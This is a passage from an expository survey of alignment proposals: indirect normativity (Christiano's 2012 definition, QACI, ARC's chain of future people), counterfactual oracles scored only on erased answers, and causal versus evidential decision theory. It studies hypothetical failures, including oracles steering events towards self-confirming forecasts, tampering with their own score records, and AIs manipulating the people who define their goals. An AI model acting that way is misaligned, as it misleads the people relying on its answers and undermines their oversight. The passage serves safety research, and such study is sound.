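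3. Let the person reflect for as long as they need, and adopt whatever values they finally settle on.

Christiano later described this as code that would produce the value of an outcome if someone ran it for a very long time. The AI has to estimate what the code would produce and act on that estimate, but nobody has to run the code.

A goal of this kind seems not to require an AI to reason about counterfactuals as people do. Once the designers have fixed the data and the programming language in which they measure simplicity, the hypothetical person's output is a mathematical fact. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the proposal, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That definition is short and exact, although nobody could count the primes. Two AIs that disagreed about which possible worlds are close to ours would still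 have to agree on n and on the hypothetical person's output.

The definition may be exact and still pick out the wrong thing. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes some ways this could happen. A brain contains a lot of detail, but the laws of physics may be short, so the simplest model that fits the record may be a model of the whole universe plus directions for finding the person in it. If an outsider with far more computing power is simulating the experiment, the outsider might be able to control its results. The formula would then reproduce the person's answers to the recorded questions but return the outsider's answers to the questions that matter.

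*Human minds are fragile*, a LessWrong post, raises a different worry, that a slightly inaccurate model of a brain might have different values from the person. Removing part of the prefrontal cortex can drastically change a person's moral judgments, and a small dose of LSD can convince someone that they can fly. Christiano replied in a comment that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a model with a small mistake soon makes bad predictions and observers can rule it out. This is a good answer for mistakes that show up in the recordings, but two models could both match a month of recordings and still diverge in the two-hundredth year of reflection, which nobody will ever observe.

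In the same comment, Christiano wrote that later ideas had mostly superseded the part about fitting a model to a person in a box. He thought the other part was probably more important. He called it "explicit" extrapolation, which means working out a person's values by asking what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

### Swapping one file for another

That environment is one of the least natural parts of the 2012 definition, since no real person has ever lived in it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake proposed an alternative called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which keeps the person in the real world and changes only a computer file.

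The AI first generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to a user's computer. The user opens the file, thinks for a day, and sends back another file, called the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. It then pursues a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different. The user's actual answer doesn't matter, because the exchange serves only to mark a place in the world where a question went in and an answer came out.

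The goal can then use that place repeatedly. The first hypothetical question might be a request for a formula that represents human values. The next would contain the user's answer and a request to improve it, and so on until the user answers that the work is finished. The AI has to imagine the same morning for every question, and each time the user knows about the earlier days only from the file.

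Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, formalized the idea of a goal defined by what a hypothetical person would decide. Their formula has to locate the question, replace it and read the answer.

It locates the question by searching for it through every universe that a computer program could generate, with simpler universes counting for more. The file is long and random, so it is unlikely to turn up elsewhere by chance. Two further large collections of data, one recorded before the question and the other after it, help to identify the right universe. To say where a file is, the formula uses a pair of programs, f and g:

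f(world) = (file, rest)

g(file, rest) = world

The program f separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and g puts the two back together. The pair must also work for every other file of the same length: if g inserts a different file, f must recover that file and the same "rest". Many pairs pass this test, so the formula weights them. Roughly,

weight = simplicity of f and g × shared past ÷ running time,

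averaged over random replacement files. "Shared past" measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original.

The hypothetical world can then be written as g(new file, rest). This resembles Pearl's intervention, because it changes the file directly, without requiring an explanation for the change. An AI that instead conditioned on the new file would have the same problem as the juror. A random one-megabyte file has a 1 in 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching any particular text. If the AI learned that the file contained a polite request for a formula, it would conclude that somebody had tampered with the generator, and it would then predict how the user would behave during an attack.

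The formula reads the answer by running the hypothetical world forwards and searching its future for another file. The answer must carry a signature, because otherwise the search would return whichever string of bits was easiest to find. The signature is a code that someone calculates from the answer and the hypothetical question together. This calculation is meant to require so much computation that the search programs cannot produce signatures of their own. Finally, the formula interprets the answer as mathematics that scores each possible action, and the AI tries to choose an action with a high score.

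Each search can pick out the wrong thing. An attacker might plant a copy of the question elsewhere, or run a simulation of the whole scene and control what happens in it. Leake and Persson try to guard against planted copies by preferring matches that are close in time. In the search for the answer, this protects against an impostor who writes a signed file a week later, but it would favour one who did so within the hour, while the user was still thinking. Leake and Persson also considered tying the formula more closely to the AI's own code and actions, but were not sure this would do much about the failures they feared.

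### What the formulas decide in advance

The word "rest" in QACI leaves open what else changes when the question changes. Suppose the computer backs up the question as soon as it arrives. Most people would assume without thinking that if the question had been different, the backup would have been too. In QACI, that depends on which pair of programs gets the most weight. A pair that changes only the original file is short, but it leads to a world in which the file and its backup disagree. Only a freak accident could have produced such a world, so it shares little of its past with ours. Changing both copies leads to a more natural world but takes more code.

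In the definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of program divides the weight by about four. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that changing both copies scores ten million times better on shared past than changing only the question. If changing both takes 10 extra bits of program, the simplicity penalty is a factor of about a million, and changing both wins by nearly ten to one. If it takes 15 extra bits, it loses by about a hundred to one, and the user would receive a question that did not match its own backup and might spend the day trying to work out why.

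This weighting serves the same purpose as Lewis's priorities. Lewis adjusted his priorities until they reproduced the counterfactuals that people accept, but QACI's designers have to choose their weighting before anyone can see which counterfactuals it produces, and the number of extra bits depends on details such as the programming language. The scheme still needs the human habit of letting the backup follow the original, and its designers are relying on the formula to reproduce that habit.

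The 2012 definition also requires choices like this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether the model of the person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, but the capacity to suffer seems to be part of what makes them care about others, so there are reasons both to leave hunger out and to keep it. The post argues that every simplification in the model, though it looks technical, becomes an ethical decision.

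| What someone has to settle | Christiano's 2012 definition | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reflects? | The person whose responses the designers recorded | The user who received the random file |
| What surrounds the person? | An environment that the designers write | The real world on that day |
| What else changes with the supposition? | Everything outside the model of the person | Whatever the winning programs change along with the file |
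| How long does the reflection last? | Until the person settles on an answer | One day per question, for as many questions as the answers call for |
| What must the AI estimate? | The output of a program far too long to run | Which programs win, and what the user would write |

If almost any sensible person would reach the same conclusions after enough reflection, then most of these choices do no harm. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes this possibility seriously, comparing the right answer to a beacon visible from any hill, but doesn't consider such agreement certain enough to risk the future on. The mathematics doesn't make that agreement any more likely.

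The last row of the table again involves human ways of thinking. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a huge limit because they have a theorem about how primes thin out. No such theorem exists for people, so an AI would have to notice that the formula describes a human being and use what it knows about real humans to guess the output. Christiano hoped an AI would do this. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, he said that we can reason about the outcome of the process, so an AI as intelligent as us should be able to as well, perhaps by watching people or asking them.

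An AI that reasons in this way is predicting people, and it has some evidence for its predictions. But its goal is still the output of the formula. If it becomes capable enough to work out that the formula picks out a simulated impostor, it has no reason to return to the human reading. The designers therefore have to know exactly what the formula specifies.

### Could an AI use such a definition?

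Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the 2012 discussion, doubted that even an AI capable of gaining power would be able to reason about such an abstract goal. An AI needs to understand things like computers, money and human weaknesses to gain power, and it can learn about these from experience. To pursue Christiano's goal, it must also connect an enormous mathematical expression to the people around it.

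Christiano had doubts about the same step, which he called the sketchy part. The AI would have to assume that its world is the kind that a simple program is likely to generate, and infer that the "simplest model" in the formula is related to the humans it can see. An AI that made this assumption might also conclude that it was living in a simulation and wonder what the simulator wanted.

Others worried about the computing power required. One commenter thought it absurd to give a problem to a huge number of simulated people on nonexistent hardware. The reply was that the AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output, and can start doing so on a weak computer. But if reasoning turned out to be a poor substitute for running the program, the AI might take over more and more resources to run it. QACI reduces this problem because its questions concern single days in the life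 of a real person and the AI can make rough guesses.

Dai's other objection is that the AI could influence the people inside the definition without sending them a signal. The 2012 process ends in a single number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. The AI's conduct can affect that number only if those people take it into account, for example by simulating a universe that contains the AI. If they predict the AI's behaviour before deciding how to define value, the AI might adopt whatever behaviour would, when predicted, lead them to choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. Dai came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

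A commenter replied that the people in the hypothetical should take no input from the AI, avoid simulating it, and deliver their result blind. This would work as long as they kept to these precautions. Dai expected that they would regard them as safety rules, and might drop them once they felt they understood the theory well enough. They would have some reason to drop them, because directing an AI well requires thinking about what it will do.

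The danger depends on how the AI imagines acting differently. If it changes only its physical action and holds everything else fixed, including the results of all calculations, then the people's prediction is also fixed and the AI cannot influence them. But the number at the end of the process is also the result of a calculation, so no action seems to change it, and the AI has no reason to do anything. To have a motive, the AI must suppose that the calculation would have come out differently if it had acted differently. This is a logical counterfactual, which supposes that a fixed calculation gives a result other than its actual one. Once the AI reasons this way, Dai's objection applies. The 2012 definition seemed to need no counterfactuals, but it works only if the AI handles logical counterfactuals, one of the hardest kinds, as its designers intend.

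QACI avoids half of this dilemma because the user's answer is a formula that scores each action directly, so the AI can compare actions without supposing that any calculation has changed. The other half remains if the user tries to predict the AI. Leake argued that the AI cannot manipulate a user whose answer it received before it began to pursue its goal, but she made an exception for this kind of influence, which requires no signal.

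People in a hypothetical may also realise that they are in one. A person who wakes up with limitless computing power and a request to define value would almost certainly notice. In QACI, the real question is random noise, so a user who opens the file and finds a readable sentence has strong evidence that this is not the real day. The formula inserts the new question without conditioning on it, but the user will still update on what they read. A user who had not expected this might suspect a prank or a break-in. Even a user who had expected it could behave oddly, since few people know how they would act if they believed that their world existed only as a step in a calculation.

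### People more like the real ones

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge starts with an AI that predicts what security cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The AI's predictions take the tampering into account, but the people watching the screen cannot see it. The problem is how to train the AI to report such facts honestly.

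The report also considers how people could use honest answers to choose between actions. They can't just ask how good an action's consequences would be, because the method is meant to get answers to clear questions that a person can understand. The distant future may depend on facts that nobody could explain to a person living today.

So the report returns to indirect normativity, this time with a chain of people. The first person leaves the decision about the distant future to someone a little later in a possible future, who has had longer to think and whose AI has kept them safe. That person can pass the decision on again. The AI must predict what these people would say, and the value of its actions depends on their answers.

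When Dai asked what advantage this had over the 2012 definition, Christiano mainly cited Dai's own objection, that an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the older formula. The new version relies on predictions that such an AI should find easy. The AI must predict fairly ordinary human behaviour, which it is good at, and the future, which any AI must predict well to gain power. As a less important reason, Christiano thought the older version depended on people so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. The older version also required the AI to answer mathematical questions far too complex for humans to check, so everything depended on how the AI connected the mathematics to the physical world.

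These changes make the supposition much less strange, because the AI now imagines futures that its own actions might bring about, as any planner does, instead of a brain without a world or a file that changes without a cause. It still has to predict people, and its goal still depends on what they would say, but an AI that was bad at imagining such futures would probably be bad at gaining power too.

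Dai still objected that, after many links, the chain may arrive at a person in a future that the AI considers very improbable. If each link selects a future that the AI gives a one in ten chance, the future reached after 30 links has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰. An AI that seeks power only has to predict likely futures, so it may never have learned to predict people in improbable ones, especially if those worlds have strange features.

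Christiano replied that he had in mind people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of very alien people, partly because an AI would find them hard to reason about and they might behave strangely. He added that the AI would reason about all these people abstractly and could not predict any particular thing they said.

This answers part of the objection. Low probability alone is no obstacle. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable, yet we can easily predict how someone who had watched it would behave afterwards. The real difficulty is strangeness, and the chain may tend towards it because somebody at every link is looking for an unusually good future. People who have had centuries of safety and excellent advice might no longer be much like us.

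Dai also asked how anyone would get an opinion from the person at the end of the chain, who would be busy with their own life. One could copy them into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but then the copy would know that its world was not real, and the earlier problem would return. Christiano answered that, ideally, these people would say what they wanted for their own future, much as they would when instructing their own AI, and nobody would ask them about a different world.

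Christiano argued that if the AI waits until those people exist to ask them, it may already have failed to gather the resources it needs to protect them, and that failure may be irreversible. They might not notice until they asked for something the AI could not provide. If the AI considers their answers in advance, it can reject a future in which it would fail them and look for a better one.

Christiano admitted that a strong form of the plan probably fails. Someone further along the chain might grow wiser and realise that an earlier step was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so a person who cares about their own life may keep quiet. People might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason. The AI would then have no incentive to avoid futures in which it has gained too little to help them.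 Christiano did not know how to handle this, though he thought that many other ways of defining values had the same problem in a worse form.

### The four proposals in 2026

Papers from 2026 mostly treat coherent extrapolated volition as an earlier idea to move away from. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as an early version of indirect normativity, but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. It aims instead at a changing target, which many people and organisations pursue in different ways. This approach does not require imagining humanity after it has finished reflecting, but it also offers no hope of one answer that everybody would accept.

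*Position* (2026) objects that the AI would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before it knew what to do. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost no goal can be achieved without them. If an AI concluded that idealised humanity would approve of a kindly meant deception, Yudkowsky's definition would direct it to deceive, while the minimum standard would forbid it. People can also check today whether a system's statements are accurate, but not what humanity would say after growing up further together. However, the standard covers only part of what an AI has to decide, and the paper defers to a plurality of human values for the rest.

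QACI has the most detailed mathematics of the four, but Leake and Persson leave several parts unfinished. They are unsure how to combine the scoring formulas that come from different guesses about where the question is, and they have no formal way to check that nothing improper is computing the signatures. They also assume a program that can use any scoring formula to choose good actions. Developers train today's language models on text, examples and ratings, which gives them no way to insert a formula as the model's goal.

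ARC's stated hopes for its research are more modest than a complete definition of value. A comment in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* says that AI should give people time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open. The commenter says that every proposal they have seen to replace people's own moral deliberation with AI seemed "really bad". Under this plan, real people do most of the reflecting, and the AI mainly has to predict which of its actions would leave them free to do it.

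## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Nobody can check an AI's idea of what a person would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, because the reflection never takes place. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, in which the hypothetical event sometimes does take place. The oracle should answer as if nobody will read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer does go unread, and the oracle earns a reward only then.

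### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle still affects the world if people act on its answers. Suppose that a company will sell 100 machines next month if nobody reads a sales forecast. If buyers read a forecast of x machines, it will sell

50 + 0.6x,

because a high forecast encourages them and a low one puts them off. The company rewards its forecaster for accuracy. A forecast of 100 leads to sales of 110, so it turns out 10 too low. Only a forecast of 125 comes true, since 50 + 0.6 × 125 = 125. Researchers call a prediction like this, which is correct once people have read it, self-confirming.

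A forecaster can end up at 125 without any plan to influence buyers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to data and release it, which changes the data. If the company first forecasts 100, sales are 110, so it raises its forecast to 110. Sales are then 116, and after the next update they are 119.6. Each round removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 125.

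The forecast of 125 is at least accurate, and no other forecast would be. The situation is worse when several predictions would come true, because something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and announcing a chance of 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the true chance. The oracle's choice among these numbers would therefore set the company's chance of success, and the question gives no basis for that choice.

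Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give an example in which an oracle could predict either "80% A, 20% B" or "30% A, 70% B", and whichever forecast it gave would prove correct. The first earns a higher expected score because its outcome is less uncertain. A reward for accuracy therefore gives an oracle that seeks high scores an incentive to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, and the most predictable futures may be terrible for people.

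### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the counterfactual oracle, removes this incentive as follows.

1. The oracle gives an answer, o, about some quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as next month's sales.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer.
3. Usually it does not. The oracle receives a reward of zero, its operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer.
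4. Occasionally the device does erase the answer. Nobody ever reads it, and the automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure (E) happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². This rule is "proper", which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the value it really expects. Answers that people read earn nothing whatever they contain, so only the expectation given an erasure counts. In an erasure, the answer cannot affect F, because nobody has seen it:

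E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E). In the sales example, the expected score in an erased month is highest when x = 100. This holds even if erasures are rare, because a 1% chance of erasure divides every expected reward by 100 without changing their order.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle can give at least one answer that would lead people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle with an ordinary reward would give that answer. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because its episode (one question, the answer and the reward) ends before anybody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram of two copies of the world. The answer influences the actual copy, but the reward depends only on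 the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

The random device also makes the hypothetical easier to interpret. The juror who supposed that there had been no brawl needed a strange explanation for what the court had heard, but a random number is enough to explain why an answer went unread. Conditioning on the erasure and intervening to cause it give the same result, because the number carries no other information about the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends a similar device for predictive models, in which people commit in advance to letting a random number decide whether they look at the output.

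In other designs, the erasure is only hypothetical. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictive system how likely an event would be if the system's output were immediately deleted. People can read every answer under both designs, but no real erasure ever tests them. The 2025 paper adds that if the hypothetical contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid.

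Actually erasing some answers avoids much of this difficulty, because the world in which nobody reads the answer then really occurs, and the oracle does not need to fill in its details as a person would. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano gives another reason to do this, which is that any case may be chosen for training after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot treat them differently from the rest, so if it behaves well in training, it should behave well in use.

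Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. With one, a company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. When people read the forecasts, an error remained. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. (A self-confirming forecast for that company would have been 10.5.)

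So training on erasures led to the answer the formula predicts. But the network's only input was a label for the company, and it had no way to represent its readers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a system that could influence people would behave the same way.

### What a forecast of 100 is worth

When the counterfactual oracle forecasts sales of 100 machines and buyers read the forecast, the company sells 110. The company has lost accuracy but gained a forecaster with no reason to push sales up or down. It would also get a single answer in cases where several predictions would each come true if published. It can't fix the error by publishing 110 instead, because sales would then be 116.

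Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer describes "the wrong world". How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the answer. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong himself warns that we expect similar outcomes with and without a prediction only because we assume the prediction won't change behaviour much.

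An oracle that predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer is well suited to giving warnings. Suppose a river will flood 40 houses unless the residents read a warning and put up barriers, in which case it will flood none. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts people read would be penalized for giving the warning, because the barriers would make it false. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads the warning, so it does best by predicting the flood. The drawback is that when the random device erases a warning, the residents' houses flood so that the system can score the answer.

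Erasing the forecast can also create conditions unlike those in a world that never had an oracle. Buyers who have come to rely on the forecast may put off their orders when it is erased. If sales in those months are 90, the oracle learns to answer 90, although the company would sell 100 if it had never had an oracle. The users must also plan what they will do when an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the oracle can usefully answer "will this medical treatment work?" only if somebody actually tests the treatment when the answer is erased. If doctors test only what the oracle recommends, they won't test the treatment after an erasure, and there will be no result to score the answer against.

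Learning from erasures alone is slow. A company that asks for one forecast a month and erases 1% of its forecasts will wait about eight years, on average, for its first training case. It could start with a system trained on old data, but that brings back some of the uncertainty about what the system has learned.

### What the scores do not settle

The reward formula does not determine what a trained system will do on every question. Suppose developers train the oracle only on sales figures from before it existed. Its forecasts could not have influenced those sales, so a system that predicts what sales would be if nobody read its forecast fits the data just as well as one that looks for self-confirming forecasts. Rubi and Johannes mainly consider this kind of training and find it unclear which system would result.

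Random erasures do separate the two systems, because a forecast of 125 scores badly in every erased month. But this works only for the kinds of question that come up often. If the oracle faces an important question just once, there is a 99% chance that people will read the answer and nobody will score it. Its answer then depends on how it generalises from ordinary questions.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms and lists problems it leaves unsolved. For example, the oracle might give answers that suit a hostile party because it predicts that this party will come to control its scores. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that the score comes from a physical system, which a capable oracle might have an incentive to interfere with.

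Christiano replies that the usual training method, which adjusts the system after each case to reduce its error, would not favour interference. He thinks the real problem is what the trained system ends up aiming at. Dai adds that it might aim for a low true error or a low recorded error, and that the two aims give the same results in training unless the system interferes with the records. Aiming for a low true error isn't safe either, Dai says, because a system could achieve it by changing the sales to match the forecast. The designers need a system that reduces its error while pretending that it has no influence on the outcome, even if it does. Dai calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The pretence is a counterfactual that the system has to apply in its own reasoning.

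The argument for safety also assumes that the oracle is myopic, meaning that it optimises only its score on the current question. An oracle that also optimised its later scores would have an incentive to give answers that lead to easier questions. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggests in the same comments that training might produce such far-sighted systems because they are simpler. Dai doubts this, because an oracle that sacrifices accuracy now to do better on later questions increases the error that training reduces. Christiano adds that most training algorithms in use are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly.

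One commenter on Rubi and Johannes asks why anyone should worry, given that oracles seem likely to be myopic by default. The reply is that myopia is more likely than not, but nothing in the training Rubi and Johannes consider pushes towards it, and nobody can yet test for it reliably. This is compatible with Dai's argument, because a far-sighted oracle that distorts its answers loses reward in erased episodes, whereas training on old data gives it no opportunity to distort them and so no penalty.

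### Other forecasts in the erased world

Erasing one answer doesn't hide any other forecast. Suppose a manager who finds the forecast erased asks the oracle the same question again and publishes the second answer. The erased answer is then scored on a month in which buyers did read a forecast. If the manager does this every time and the oracle repeats its answer, training moves the answer back towards 125. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes expect people would ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

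Several oracles can cause the same problem even if everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. If each prediction is correct given the other, the two together are self-confirming.

The sales example shows how little protection is left. Suppose two oracles forecast the same sales, their forecasts normally agree, and buyers rely on whichever one they can read. If each oracle's operators independently erase 1% of its forecasts, a forecast x settles where

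x = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (50 + 0.6x),

which is about 124. If the operators share a random number and always erase both forecasts together, the answer returns to 100. This requires them to know about each other and cooperate.

The safety argument has another gap if an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about what similar systems choose, as evidential decision theory recommends and causal decision theory does not. An erased answer cannot cause anything, so E(F | E, o) equals E(F | E). But if a near-copy of the oracle tends to give matching answers elsewhere, o is evidence about what people there are reading, and therefore about F. The equation then fails, and the oracle again has a reason to consider what its answer would bring about. Rubi and Johannes think such an oracle might even accept a worse score on one question if this indicated that similar oracles were making choices that helped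 it, which would undo the benefit of myopia. They hope training produces causal reasoning by default, but an evidential oracle could behave identically on all the training data.

### The safest suppositions and the trainable ones

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind. Predicting a hypothetical world does not guarantee consequence-blindness. Someone asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends.

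They compare several worlds that an oracle might predict.

| What the oracle supposes | Can developers train for it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees this answer until the outcome is known | Yes, with random erasures | People ask again or read other forecasts |
| This oracle does not exist | No known method | People in that world build another one |
| Nobody can build any oracle | No known method | The world is very unlike ours |
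| A simple system with fixed forecasts replaces the oracle | Perhaps | Somebody must choose the simple system |

If the oracle supposes only that it doesn't exist, the question is still evidence that people want an oracle's answer. The oracle may then predict that they will build a replacement, which will make the same supposition and predict another replacement, until the chain reaches a self-confirming answer. The chain stops if the oracle instead supposes that nobody can build an oracle. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise concludes that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI.

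Training requires some occasions on which the supposition is true. Developers can hide an answer in a randomly chosen month, but the supposition is safest when it removes every other predictor, and they cannot arrange a month in which oracles are impossible. Answers given under that supposition may not be useful either. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, but would be a poor source of policies for delaying advanced AI.

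This supposition also depends heavily on how the AI fills in the details. Ordinary software already makes predictions that affect markets, and people can create a bubble without machines. Somebody has to decide which of these count as oracles and what the world would be like without them. If the AI decides differently from its designers, the erased episodes can't correct it.

A commenter proposes keeping the oracles and supposing, as a law of nature, that nobody can ever read their predictions. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, and their world might be more like ours. Another commenter objects that people who got no answer from one oracle would build one that worked. The proposed law rules that out, but developers couldn't stage such a world, just as they couldn't stage one without oracles. The AI would also have to work out what stops people from reading a screen.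 If every attempt to read it broke a natural law, the world would be very distant from ours by Lewis's priorities.

The simple replacement seems more practical. If buyers read a fixed forecast of 100, sales are 110, so the oracle answers 110. When people read that answer, sales are 116, and the error is 6 instead of 10. Developers could probably train the oracle this way by showing readers the fixed forecast in randomly chosen months. Those months would also be less strange than months with no forecast.

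It also matters whether the supposition that nobody reads the answer is built into the oracle's objective or its beliefs. Random erasures train an oracle that may know people usually read its answers, but whose objective concerns the world in which they don't. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know that anyone will read them, since it would see nothing to influence. They consider this much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the oracle's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could not infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

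### Designs that allow for readers

Two designs from 2026 assume that people will read the answer, and they try to control how the system chooses among self-confirming predictions. In Heitzig's design, the oracle reports a range of values built by a fixed procedure. The procedure starts with what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, adds what would happen if people read that value, and continues until no new values appear. For the company's sales, the range is 100 to 125. If an ambiguous forecast never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual numbers in it would, sales stay within the range however buyers interpret it, and the oracle has no choice to make.

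The founder gets a less satisfying answer. In Heitzig's worked example, her chance of success would be 40% if the oracle declined to answer, and repeated updating lowers that figure to 10%. The reported values all lie between 10% and 40%, although a forecast of 90% would also have come true. A more even-handed version of the rule reports everything from 10% to 90%, a range too wide to help her much. Both versions start from a counterfactual, because somebody has to estimate what would happen if the oracle stayed silent.

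Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work between two parts of a system. A predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, treating publication as an intervention. Its developers never reward it for the effects of what the system publishes. A separate program, which people can inspect, then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

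q = the predictor's estimate, given do(publish q).

For the company, that forecast is 125. An ordinary forecaster reaches the same number, but here no reward pushes the predictor towards it. If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the program chooses by rules that people wrote in advance, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

This design relies on the predictor to handle "do" as intended. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this partly with small staged cases where a prediction does affect the outcome. Their safety argument covers a single predictor, and they leave for future work whether it holds when several interact.

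## Whether an AI would correct its own way of evaluating choices

Unlike an oracle, which can leave the acting to its users, an AI that acts for itself has to compare the actions it could take. It will take only one of them, so most of what it compares never happens. Every rule for making decisions therefore includes a view about counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that intelligence alone would not be enough for an AI to notice that a bad view was costing it money and repair it.

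A program whose code and inputs completely determine what it does will take exactly one action. Asking what would have happened if it had taken another means imagining the same code giving a different output from the same inputs, and someone has to decide what else in the world would change as well.

The two standard ways to evaluate a choice are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). EDT conditions on the action, as if the agent had just learned that it would act that way. CDT intervenes on the action, changing only the action and its effects.

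EDT has an obvious weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with an AI that trades shares. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will hit one of its companies and cost the AI $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly what the AI will do. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher honestly explains all this in the letter.

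An EDT agent pays. If it conditions on paying, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it conditions on refusing, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an AI that pays will get the letter whenever there isn't one. Its expected loss, in millions of dollars, is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2,

while an AI that always refuses has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = 0.6. EDT makes the same kind of mistake here as the juror who inferred a conspiracy from a remark in court. A CDT agent sees that its payment has no effect on the scandal, and refuses.

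### A game against an exact copy

CDT does worse in a different case. Two identical programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each knows they are identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Neither program's choice causes the other's, so a CDT agent treats the copy's choice as already settled. It gives the copy some probability p of cooperating and calculates:

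- cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- defect: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1. Someone who assumes that the choices will match compares only two outcomes, getting 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and so cooperates.

Like the woman who missed her train, the CDT agent reasons in the ordinary way. It imagines one thing changed and keeps everything that does not causally depend on it the same. Here, that leads it to consider an impossible situation, in which one copy cooperates while the other defects.

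If the other player makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m on average and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), so cooperating is better whenever m is above three-quarters. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI could be in this position with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and might predict it correctly nine times out of ten.

### Rewriting the code before and after the copying

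Suppose the CDT agent can change its own code, and knows what is coming:

1. At time 1, it has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. At time 2, somebody copies it.
3. At time 3, each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. At time 4, the copies play the game.

At time 1 there is only one program, and both copies will be identical to whatever it becomes. Its rewrite therefore causes both copies' choices. The agent will get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it becomes a program that cooperates with its copy. CDT recommends the rewrite, so the agent does correct itself at this point.

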